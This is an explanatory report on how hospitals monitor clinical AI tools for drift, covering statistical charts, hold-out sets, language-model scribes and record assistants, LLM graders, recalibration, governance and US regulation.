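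They tested their method, a form of CUSUM chart, on past surgical records with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The chart raised an alarm for the locked version of the model during the Covid-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

### Weighting by the chance of treatment

If a hospital knows each patient's chance of treatment, it can weight the untreated patients to represent everyone who was flagged. It counts each untreated patient 1 / (1 − q) times, where q is the chance that staff would treat a similar patient. In the table, the untreated patients with low blood pressure each count five times, because staff left only one in five untreated. The others each count 1.67 times. Nine untreated patients in each group deteriorated, so the weighted total is 9 × 5 + 9 × 1.67, or 60 out of 100, the correct figure.

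Weighting untreated patients works only if the hospital has recorded everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and if every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If staff treat 98% of a group, each untreated patient counts 50 times, and one unusual case can swing the result. If staff treat the whole group, there are no untreated patients to weight. An accurate tool makes such high treatment rates more likely, because staff have good reason to follow it.

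A patient's chance of being treated also changes as clinicians' habits change. A hospital therefore has to estimate these chances after launch, before monitoring begins, and keep checking that the estimates still hold.

### Withholding some alerts at random

If a hospital withholds scores at random, evaluators don't need to know why staff treated some patients and not others. The tool scores everyone, but the hospital hides the scores of a randomly chosen group, known as a hold-out set. This amounts to a silent run on a fraction of the patients, while staff still see the scores for the rest.

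Suppose a hospital hides 100 of the 1,000 alerts its tool generates in a year. If about 60 of those 100 patients deteriorate, the tool is still as accurate as it was. If only 30% of the patients whose alerts were shown deteriorate, the alerts are also helping. The 60% estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because it is based on only 100 patients, so this check would miss a small decline in accuracy. The hospital can also retrain the model on the patients whose alerts were hidden, known as the hold-out set, so that the model doesn't learn from its own effects.

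The held-out patients still receive ordinary care, so their results show the risk without the tool rather than the risk without treatment. Hiding an alert also may not remove its influence. Doctors who have seen many alerts may start to treat similar patients the same way without one, which would make the tool's benefit look smaller than it is.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues studied how large the hold-out group should be if the hospital wants to retrain the model on it. A small group makes the retrained model inaccurate for everyone, while a large one denies more patients the benefit of the score. They prove that, with a well-chosen group, the total cost for N patients grows only about as fast as N^(2/3). Eight times as many patients would raise the total cost about fourfold, so the cost per patient would roughly halve. This favours sharing a hold-out group across a large health system. However,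 the proof assumes that a more accurate score leads directly to better outcomes, which may not hold if staff have stopped reading the alerts.

A hospital can also randomise whole wards or clinicians instead of individual patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial the best test of whether a tool is safe to use. Fosset and colleagues likewise argue that monitoring cannot replace trials.

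### Choosing a strategy by causal reasoning

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several of these approaches in a simulated hospital. A model there predicts readmission within 30 days, and clinicians either book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. The researchers first mapped how the prediction, the clinician's decision and the outcome affect one another, then used the map to decide what each method could validly measure.

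They considered three standards for the model:

- Its positive and negative results are correct often enough on average.
- They are correct often enough in each of several chosen groups of patients.
- Its predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient.

They tested each standard on data from clinicians who chose freely and on data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up, for a total of six methods. A seventh method ignored the feedback. Each method had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The model's accuracy worsened after patient 500, in 12 different ways.

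The method that ignored the feedback was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the alerts had already lowered the observed share of correct predictions before anything went wrong. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the methods that accounted for feedback, those using the third standard consistently detected the most changes.

Randomising who got a follow-up appointment sped up detection when the change affected patients who had one, because clinicians booked relatively few when the choice was theirs. But it slowed detection when the change affected patients without an appointment, because it left fewer of them to observe.

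Feng and colleagues conclude that the third standard, applied to ordinary hospital data, is a reasonable choice for this model. It needs no random assignment and no estimate of each patient's chance of treatment. It still assumes that clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for their decisions, and the simulation did not test what happens when they do. Randomisation protects against this problem, which hospital data alone cannot rule out, so it is more valuable in practice than the simulation suggests. An alarm can also mean that the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

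### Is it ethical to withhold an alert?

The objection to hiding the score is that a doctor with access to an accurate risk score has a duty to consider it. Hiding it may harm the patient to benefit others. In the hypothetical hospital, hiding 100 alerts would lead about 30 patients to deteriorate who would otherwise have stayed well.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out set, because without one the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, while a hold-out set confines the harm to a limited group. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If a hospital retrained the score on women who had taken aspirin because of it, the new version could dangerously underestimate other women's risk. Chislett and colleagues add that held-out patients can still have every treatment their doctor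 would otherwise offer.

Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them might work badly for everyone else. Randomising whole hospitals treats patients in the same place equally, but makes care depend on where people live. Chislett and colleagues accept that some hold-out sets would be wrong even with consent, if the patients could come to serious harm.

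The argument for withholding a tool from a hold-out set of patients is persuasive when the tool's benefit is unproven, because nobody knows whether those patients are losing anything. It is weaker when the tool clearly saves lives. Such a tool also has the largest effect on the outcomes it predicts, so the hospitals that most need a hold-out set have the strongest reason not to use one.

A hospital could reduce the harm by withholding fewer alerts for patients in greater danger. For example, it could withhold 20% of borderline alerts, 2% of high-risk ones and none for patients in immediate danger. Because the hospital sets these chances, it knows how to weight the results, but it would learn nothing about how patients whose alerts are never withheld would fare without them.

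Working examples are scarce. Hospitals do use silent runs, as in London and Massachusetts, but mainly to test a tool before relying on it. A trial described in *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* comes closer to random withholding. It compares patients whose doctors receive AI prompts about preventing blood clots with patients whose doctors do not. The trial is meant to test whether the prompts prevent clots, and under its protocol it will not diagnose or correct drift in the model. If the hospitals also store the comparison group's scores, they could use the same data to check for drift.

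## How are tools built on language models monitored?

Hospitals use language models mainly to write and search text. An ambient scribe records a visit and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and signs. At UW Health in Wisconsin, about 800 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants use one, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout*. Record assistants summarise a patient's record or answer questions about it. Stanford Medicine built one called ChatEHR, and Duke University's health system built one called Scout. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) also describes a commercial assistant that combines the record with a medical reference work to support decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

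The AUC and similar measures work poorly for these tools because no single outcome label covers everything that can be right or wrong in a summary. A sepsis alert is either right or wrong, and the patient's later course often shows which. But a summary might contain 30 correct statements and one wrong date, and leave out an allergy.

The errors also differ in how dangerous they are. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, from a Dutch clinic, describes a scribe that wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", or plant care. Another draft advised continuing chemotherapy after a patient had only described their cancer history. In a simple error count, the two weigh the same, but a doctor is much more likely to notice the first.

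One changed answer is not evidence of drift, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can also give different outputs for the same input. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tested models that answer questions by searching databases of patient records, and ran each task five times. The share of tasks that a model got right at least once was more than 36 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time. Randomness can easily produce a gap that size. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will almost always succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed all five times only 33% of the time.

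### Where the drift comes from

The company that supplies the language model can change it without telling anyone, which *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* calls service drift. A hospital can often ask for a fixed version, but it can't keep that version for good, because every request to a model fails once the supplier shuts it down. *When the Model Retires* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which withdrew all its Claude 3.x models in the seven months to April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' warning.

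A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends that hospitals consider freezing versions and testing again before any upgrade. But Guan and colleagues warn that a frozen model's medical knowledge goes out of date.

The hospital can also cause drift by editing the model's instructions or changing the documents the model reads. Scout originally let staff search a patient's entire record. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced that option with a two-year window, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Full-record searches were expensive but made up 32% of tasks in May. After the change, the same model could give a different answer to the same question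 about an operation five years ago.

The way staff use a tool can also change. They may edit its drafts less as automation complacency sets in, or ask it questions it was never tested on. Duke's randomised trial of Scout covered seven specialties and found that the tool saved time without reducing accuracy. In total, 2,635 users in more than 20 specialties gave Scout 80,465 tasks, with 46,485 different wordings, between the start of the trial in September 2025 and August 2026. Yeh and colleagues did not measure accuracy again on this wider use. At Stanford, only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched anything in MedHELM, a large collection of medical tests for language models.

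### How much answers change between versions

The best-known measurement of drift in language models dates from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51% (Zhang, 2026, *Same Name, Moving Target*). Guan and colleagues note that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which contributed to its lower scores. They also describe a test in which GPT-4 took a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and changed 25.5% of its answers. Some of those changes may have been random variation, which researchers could estimate by giving the exam twice on the same day.

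Later clinical tests have found that chatbots' answers can get better or worse over time. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 cases in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to clinical guidelines and others were further away.

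*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) had models sort hospital discharge summaries by the main kind of admission. Switching to another model changed the category for close to half of the summaries, a bigger effect than rewording the instructions. The comparison measures agreement between models, so it doesn't show which model was right. But a hospital that used the categories to count its admissions could see a large apparent shift in its mix of patients when only the model had changed.

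### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

The most direct check for a version change is to rerun a stored set of test cases. For each case, the hospital stores the patient's record or the recording, the instructions, and either a correct answer or a list of what a good answer must contain. It runs the current version on these cases several times to learn how much the results vary by chance. Before adopting a new version, it runs that version on the same cases and compares the results case by case.

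The hospital has to compare the old and new versions case by case because an average can hide new failures. Suppose the old version passes 180 of 200 cases and the new one passes 184. The update could have fixed 16 cases and broken 12 others. If those 12 all involve drug doses, the hospital should probably refuse the update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can break individual cases while raising average accuracy, and that no single signal, such as the model's confidence, predicts which cases will break, so the hospital has to rerun the cases and check the results.

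Stanford has seven automations that apply fixed instructions to many records, for example to find patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Staff rerun each automation's test set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model. They also periodically re-extract some of the test patients' records, which can reveal changes in the data supply even if the model hasn't changed. Clinicians' verdicts on live results go into the test set so that it reflects current patients.

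Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) evaluated a scribe called Hyperscribe in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 visits, most of them real, and the team scored ten notes per visit from each of seven versions of the scribe.

| Version | Median score | A quarter of notes scored no higher than |
|---|---|---|
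| Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New instructions and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Section-by-section processing | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter instructions | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Three rounds of engineering barely changed Hyperscribe's median score, and then newer language models raised it by 11 points. An update from a model supplier can evidently affect the score more than anything the hospital or the scribe's maker does, and the next update could just as well lower it. Canvas Medical makes Hyperscribe and employs several of the researchers. It also uses the same test cases to decide which changes to release, so the scores may overstate how well the scribe does on new patients.

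The clinicians spent 919 hours on the criteria, including training, but testing each new version then cost only about $3,600. They found it hard to turn treatment plans into criteria. The test also missed faults that users encountered in practice, such as being unable to stop a paused recording.

### How many notes to review

A fixed test set covers only the questions its makers thought of. A hospital can check a tool's current work by having clinicians compare a random sample of its notes with the recording or the patient's record.

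Suppose a certain error, such as a wrong drug dose, occurs in 1% of notes. The chance that a random sample of n notes contains none is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that figure has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

So the hospital needs about 300 notes. For any rare error, the number of notes needed is roughly 3 divided by the error's frequency, so an error that occurs in one note per 1,000 takes about 3,000 notes.

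The calculation assumes that the reviewer spots every error. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the hospital needs to review about 600 notes. Finding one error is also weak evidence that such errors have become more common. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, the hospital would have to review nearly 1,000 notes, even if it knew the earlier rate exactly.

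Before Scout's wide release, reviewers at Duke checked 187 of its statements and found no fabrications. That result is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%. At that rate, more than a quarter of summaries with 20 statements would contain at least one fabrication.

Reviewing a few hundred notes is feasible. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They looked for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations (invented content) and bias, and rated from 0 to 5 how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. A random sample of 356 notes would have a 97% chance of including at least one instance of an error that occurs in 1% of notes. If doctors choose which notes to assess, though, the sample may over-represent notes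 that annoyed them.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring tools by capability, such as summarising or extracting information. A hospital could then pool samples from several tools that summarise, and reach 300 samples sooner. But if only one tool had a fault, pooling would make it harder to detect.

UW Health found a serious fault by checking whether each note contained evidence for the diagnosis codes that the doctor had entered. After a change to the note template, the share of codes with such evidence fell from 79% to 35%, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). The template caused the drop, not the language model. The old template had displayed the visit's diagnoses, which reminded doctors to document them, and the new one did not. Accuracy recovered after the hospital redesigned the template and trained its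 staff. Doctors' time on notes and after-hours work did not change significantly when accuracy recovered, so a hospital that tracked only efficiency could have missed the problem.

### Tracking what staff edit

Hospitals can automatically compare every scribe draft with the signed note, but the amount of editing is hard to interpret. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly deleted, merged and reorganised text. One small group edited very little and another edited heavily, so the average can fall just because more light editors start using the tool.

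An update can also reduce editing without making the facts more accurate. A doctor quoted in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* welcomed an upgrade that made the drafts "less colloquial", which presumably left less to rephrase. The most important correction in a 400-word note may be a one-word change, such as "left" to "right". *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* criticizes scores that compare whole notes because they do not show what content changed.

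*Actionable Feedback* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, to separate the edits between the draft and the final note into single-purpose changes and label each one, for example as the correction of a factual error or an omission. A hospital could use this method to count factual corrections separately from changes of style.

Even that count is as ambiguous as the override rate. Drafts can improve while doctors check them less, as in this invented example:

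| Per 100 notes | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors in the drafts | 50 | 20 |
| Errors that doctors correct | 40 | 5 |
| Errors left in the signed notes | 10 | 15 |

The signed notes from an AI scribe can get worse even as doctors make fewer corrections to its drafts. For example, corrections could fall from 40 to five because the drafts contain 20 errors instead of 50 and doctors catch 25% of them instead of 80%. The signed notes would then contain 15 errors instead of 10. Hospitals can detect this by having reviewers compare the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits.

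Staff often read a record assistant's answers without editing them. Shah, Ambers and colleagues warn that staff may check such answers less as they get used to them, and suggest tracking how often users open the source documents. Scout would suit this kind of monitoring because each statement links to its evidence.

### Grading by another language model

Clinicians can't read thousands of AI-written summaries a month, so hospitals increasingly have a second language model grade them. Stanford graded ChatEHR's summaries this way in its July 2025 pilot, and again on a 10% sample of conversations after the system's wide release that September. Software cuts each summary into short pieces and finds up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record for each piece. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges whether those passages support the piece. An unsupported claim counts as a hallucination if nothing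 in the record matches it, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it.

| | July 2025 | September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries graded | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

These figures show no decline, but they are weak evidence that the tool itself was stable, because the number of users had grown from about 150 to more than 1,000 and the new users may have asked for easier summaries. The grading also covers only what a summary contains, so a summary that left out a serious allergy could still get a perfect score. The grader may also count a true statement as a hallucination if the supporting passage is not among the 200 that the software finds.

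User feedback alone would be a poor way to monitor these tools. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any. For the most common task, summarising a patient's history, they approved of 73% of the answers they rated, although half of the graded summaries contained two or more unsupported claims. Many of those claims may have been trivial, or the users may not have noticed them.

A hospital can trust a grader to the extent that it agrees with clinicians. UW Health built a language model to audit diagnosis codes, and its results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of professional coders. Correlation measures whether two sets of results rise and fall together, so a grader that always scored ten points too low would still have a perfect correlation. A constant error like this does little harm in monitoring because a real decline would still show, but it would matter if the hospital had set a minimum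 acceptable score.

A grader can also make the same mistakes as the tool it checks. In the test of AI for brain bleeds, all five checking models repeated 23% of the commercial tool's mistakes. If a scribe and its grader misread the same abbreviation, the grader will approve the error every time, and grading a larger sample won't catch it. So hospitals still need clinicians to read some of the outputs the grader passed.

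The grader can drift as well. Suppose 2% of a tool's statements are unsupported, and the grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. The measured error rate is then 3.8%. If a new version of the grader wrongly flags only 1% of the sound statements, the measured rate drops by about a quarter, to 2.8%, even though the tool has not changed.

Real replacements can have much larger effects. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), the recommended successor to a retired model reversed 19 of 50 approve-or-decline decisions, and approvals fell from 23 to six. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of models that judge whether documents match a search got some judgements wrong that older versions had got right.

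A hospital can test a new grader as it would any other tool. It can keep a few hundred outputs that clinicians have already graded, and run both the old and the new grader on them before it switches. If it has also stored the monitored tool's earlier outputs, it can regrade them with the new grader, so that the whole trend comes from one grader.

### The FDA's jury of models

The FDA is funding a large test of whether several language models grade radiology reports better than a single model does. It awarded Cognita Imaging an 18-month, $1.29 million contract that took effect on 22 June 2026, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). Cognita will build a "jury" of language models to grade reports written by people and by AI, and will apply it to about one million patient exams.

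In traditional studies, radiologists read a few hundred cases. If a condition appears in one exam in 10,000, a study of that size will probably contain no examples, while a million exams should contain about 100. With a million exams, results can also be compared between scanner makes, care settings and patient groups.

A jury helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If they all err on the same reports, the vote is no more accurate than one grader. Juries of language models trained on similar text are likely to fall between these two cases.

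Cognita plans to send reports to radiologists when the jury disagrees strongly or finds a clinically significant discrepancy. The radiologists will then decide whether the fault lies with the report, the jury or an ambiguous original. This is a sensible use of their time, but it would not expose errors that every juror missed. Finding those would require checking a random sample of the reports that the jury unanimously passed. According to its announcement on Business Wire, Cognita develops AI for interpreting X-rays and CT scans, the kind of product such a jury would grade, so it also has an interest in the outcome.

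## Who does the monitoring, and what happens after an alarm?

In 2024, 79% of US hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of it after launch. This figure comes from a national survey in which 1,587 hospitals reported using predictive AI (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

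| Hospitals that checked their predictive AI | All or most models | Some or few models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| For bias | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| After launch | 58% | 20% | 79% |

Another 18% of hospitals did not know whether they checked their models after launch, so only about 3% said that they didn't (figures are rounded). *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of US regulation, gives a lower figure of 58.1% for hospitals that did any monitoring, but that is the share that monitored all or most of their models.

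The 2024 survey probably overstates how many hospitals would notice drift. Its question covered "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that tested a model once, a month after launch, could answer yes. The survey also covered only predictive AI, so it doesn't show how hospitals check generative AI. A year later, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the 2024 share, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026).

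In the survey by Chang and colleagues, three-quarters of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds (66%) named a special AI committee, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Sharing the work can bring in more expertise, but it can also let each group assume that another is doing it. In *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, from Becker's Hospital Review, quality leader Lawday says that most organisations may have no defined owner for continuing AI monitoring, although they have one for drugs and equipment.

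*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a review of 12 studies, reports that nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live is too strong, because studies often end soon after launch and may leave out the hospital's routine arrangements. The finding is also compatible with the survey, since a hospital's data team can follow a model's AUC every month while the nurses who answer its alerts have no regular way to tell the team what they see.

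### The programmes at Vanderbilt and Duke

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, whose suicide-risk model appeared to worsen when the hospital applied it to more patients, has built a monitoring system called VAMOS. Peter Embi, who leads the work, calls the idea behind it "algorithmovigilance", by analogy with monitoring drugs for side effects. In slides published by UT System (2025), he describes a cycle in which a hospital uses an algorithm, measures its effects and changes it in response.

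The system's dashboard shows each model's accuracy, its fairness to different groups of patients and signs of drift, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. The dashboard's designers held nine sessions with clinicians, hospital leaders and technical experts, then interviewed eight people about a working version. Vanderbilt University's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) reports that users wanted summaries they could expand for detail. A committee with dozens of models to review needs to see which one has a problem before it looks closely at any chart.

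A dashboard of accuracy figures can miss use drift. Susannah Rose, a Vanderbilt researcher interviewed by the Digital Medicine Society, gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts kidney function in intensive-care patients. If its score were visible throughout the record system, a doctor might rely on it for an outpatient and wrongly conclude that the patient was healthy. To catch this, the hospital would have to track where staff view the score as well as how accurate it is.

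At Duke University's health system, a model passes through four phases: development, a silent run, an evaluation of its effect on care, and general use. At each checkpoint, reviewers decide whether it may continue. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues reported that Duke started this programme in January 2021 and was managing 52 models under it. The checkpoints make it hard for an untested model to reach patients, but drift begins after the last checkpoint. *AEGIS*, which proposes an automated alternative, describes Duke's later monitoring as periodic human review with no specified test for drift.

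If two people each spent two days a year reviewing each of 52 models, that alone would take 208 working days, or about one full-time job. This would leave no time for investigating alarms or reading samples of AI-written notes. Budgets for AI governance and safety are modest. A Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders in late 2025, summarised by the Advisory Board (2025), found that the median hospital had allotted this work 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety.

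### From the alarm to the cause

After an alarm, the first step is to rule out a data fault, because the check is often quick and a new model would not fix the fault. Suppose a score that warns of deterioration normally flags 13% of patients, and the share drops to 8% overnight. Patients' health rarely improves that much in a day, so an analyst would compare the inputs from before and after the drop. They might find that creatinine results have stopped arriving and the software is filling in a normal value for everyone.

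*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a team that prepared for this kind of search. The team's model decided when to suppress a reminder for shingles vaccination. The team kept daily logs of alerts, vaccine orders and suppressed reminders, and produced weekly reports. If the number of alerts departed from its usual pattern on some date, staff could look up that day's alerts alongside the patients' records to find the source, which they could not do without stored inputs.

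If the data are sound, the hospital has to consider the patients, the outcome labels and the staff. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that senior clinicians and safety teams interpret the figures together. They would look at accuracy, override rates, IT complaints, near misses and recent software changes. They would then judge how many patients a problem affects, how long it has lasted and how much harm it could do. A statistician working alone might not know, for example, that a ward changed its sepsis protocol on the day the errors began.

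The cause largely determines the remedy:

| What the hospital finds | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| An input is missing, late or in the wrong units | Repair the input and rescore the affected patients |
| The ranking is sound but the risks or alert rate are wrong | Recalibrate the scores or reset the threshold |
| The ranking has become worse | Retrain or replace the model |
| The tool fails in one group of patients or on one machine | Restrict its use until someone fixes the fault |
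| Staff check less or use the tool for something new | Change training, staffing or access to the tool |
| Patients could come to serious harm and the cause is unclear | Suspend the tool |

Staff can easily forget to rescore patients after fixing a fault. In the creatinine example, restoring the laboratory feed gives correct scores from then on, but some patients may already have gone without an alert because of the fault. Staff need a list of those patients while there is still time to help them.

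### Recalibration

The usual way to recalibrate a risk score is logistic recalibration:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's original risk and p′ is the corrected one. The intercept a raises or lowers every patient's odds by the same factor, and the slope b moves the predictions closer together or further apart. The analyst estimates both from recent patients whose outcomes are known. If the model is still well calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1, so the risks stay the same. If a is 0 and b is 0.8, a risk of 90% becomes 85% and a risk of 10% becomes 15%, which suits a model whose predictions have become too extreme.

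In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the illness became rarer, so the printed risk of 30% was about twice the true rate. Changing only the intercept fixes this. Everyone's odds have to be multiplied by 0.39, so a is ln 0.39, about −0.95, and the printed risk becomes 14%.

Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it can't improve the AUC. If the hospital had set the tool to alert at a risk of 20%, correcting 30% to 14% would switch off every alert, including those for the 16 ill patients the tool still finds. After recalibrating, the hospital therefore has to decide again what level of risk justifies a nurse's visit. Breast-screening services faced a similar decision when they reset thresholds to bring down recall rates.

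### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Retraining can correct more faults than recalibration, but it needs more data because it may estimate hundreds of numbers rather than one or two. If few recent patients had the outcome, a retrained model can fit chance patterns in that small group and do worse on later patients.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test for choosing between updates. It tries corrections of increasing complexity on recent patients and recommends the simplest one that is not clearly less accurate than the more complex ones. In simulations, the test generally recommended:

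- no update when nothing had changed;
- no update or a modest recalibration when the mix of patients had changed;
- a new intercept when the outcome had become more or less common;
- a full refit when the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed.

The recommended updates gave calibration at least as good as more complex ones did, which is good evidence against retraining a model without first checking whether a simpler update would be enough. But when the researchers tried the test on two models for US veterans' hospitals, small samples led it to recommend simpler updates than later results would have justified. A hospital with little data may therefore need to repeat the test as it records more outcomes.

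Even estimating a new intercept requires a fair number of cases. If a hospital uses 1,000 patients with similar risks, of whom 50 had the outcome, the correction to the odds could be anywhere from 25% too low to 33% too high within the margin of error. With 200 patients and 10 outcomes, it could be off by almost a factor of two in either direction, so adjusting a sound model could easily make it worse.

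Some models don't need an update. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for surgical patients, contrasts two models tested on data from new hospitals. PERISCOPE ranked patients better and was better calibrated after local adaptation, while GloSSI remained fairly stable without it. These tests compare hospitals rather than years, but they are another reason not to update every model on the same schedule.

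Retraining is the better choice when the model no longer ranks patients correctly by risk, as happened with the Boston sepsis model. But the hospital has to choose the training records carefully, because records from patients whom the old model helped can lead the new one to underestimate the risk for similar patients.

A retrained model is in effect a new tool, so it needs its own silent run and a new baseline. *AEGIS* proposes fixed rules for deciding whether to release one. It compares each new version with a minimum safe performance and with a fixed reference, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. A test with a sepsis model produced all four decisions. The fixed reference helps guard against gradual decline. If a hospital compared each version only with the previous one and tolerated a loss of 0.01 in AUC each time, AUC could fall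 by 0.10 over ten updates without any single update failing the check.

### Who may switch a tool off, and who may restart it?

Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should settle this question before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's report on the talk, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), distinguishes three powers that someone must have: to override the tool for the patient at hand, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide when it is safe to use again.

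It makes sense for different people to hold the powers to override a recommendation, suspend the tool and restart it. A nurse or doctor with a patient can't wait for a committee, so any qualified clinician should be free to override a recommendation, as Adam Hart did when he refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert. Suspending the tool affects every patient on the unit, so that decision needs someone with a wider view who is on call at night and at weekends. Restarting it is less urgent and should require evidence that the fault is gone, and preferably the agreement of someone who did not build or buy the tool.

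*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each tool have a named clinical owner, backed by a committee with clinical, technical, safety and legal expertise. Before launch, the committee would approve the tool's purpose, the eligible patients, the measures to monitor and the procedure for updates. The hospital would also keep its own record of which version it is running, so that it could connect a change in results to an update even if the vendor had not announced one. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a hospital should be able to return to the previous version. If the tool runs on a vendor's computers, the contract would have to guarantee this ability.

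Suspending a tool deprives patients of whatever help it was giving them. When the illness in the 1,000-patient example became rarer, most alerts were false, but the tool still found 80% of ill patients. Switching it off because of the false alarms could mean those patients are found late. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses could no longer cope with them, which is a stronger reason than a poor performance figure. Whatever the reason, staff need to know what to do without the tool. If the alerts replaced a four-hourly check of vital signs, staff have to restart that check the day the alerts stop.

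### US rules, and the tools that escape them

In the United States, the strictest duties apply only to medical devices. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that AI counts as a device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Scheduling software, billing software and scribes that only transcribe visits usually fall outside this definition, but a scribe might become a device if it started to suggest diagnoses.

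Some risk scores fall under a separate exemption for decision support, which Congress created in 2016. It covers software that advises health professionals without analysing medical images or signals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* notes that, under the FDA's 2026 guidance, professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. Nobody has to check whether they still do so after two years of correct advice, even though the exemption depends on this habit and automation complacency weakens it.

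*Addressing the "elephant in the room" of AI clinical decision support* warned in 2022 that algorithms from vendors of medical record software could spread through hospitals without any outside check on their accuracy. It proposes regulating the organisations that develop and adapt these algorithms, because a regulator could not review every local version of them.

A device's manufacturer can get advance permission for certain updates through a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's final 2025 guidance, the plan should include the proposed changes, the method for testing them and an assessment of their effects. For example, a company could plan to set a new threshold whenever a scanner maker upgrades its software, and promise to release that threshold only if the AI still finds a stated share of cancers. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the change without a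 new application. This makes it faster to fix a tool that has drifted, but the plan doesn't require the company to look for drift.

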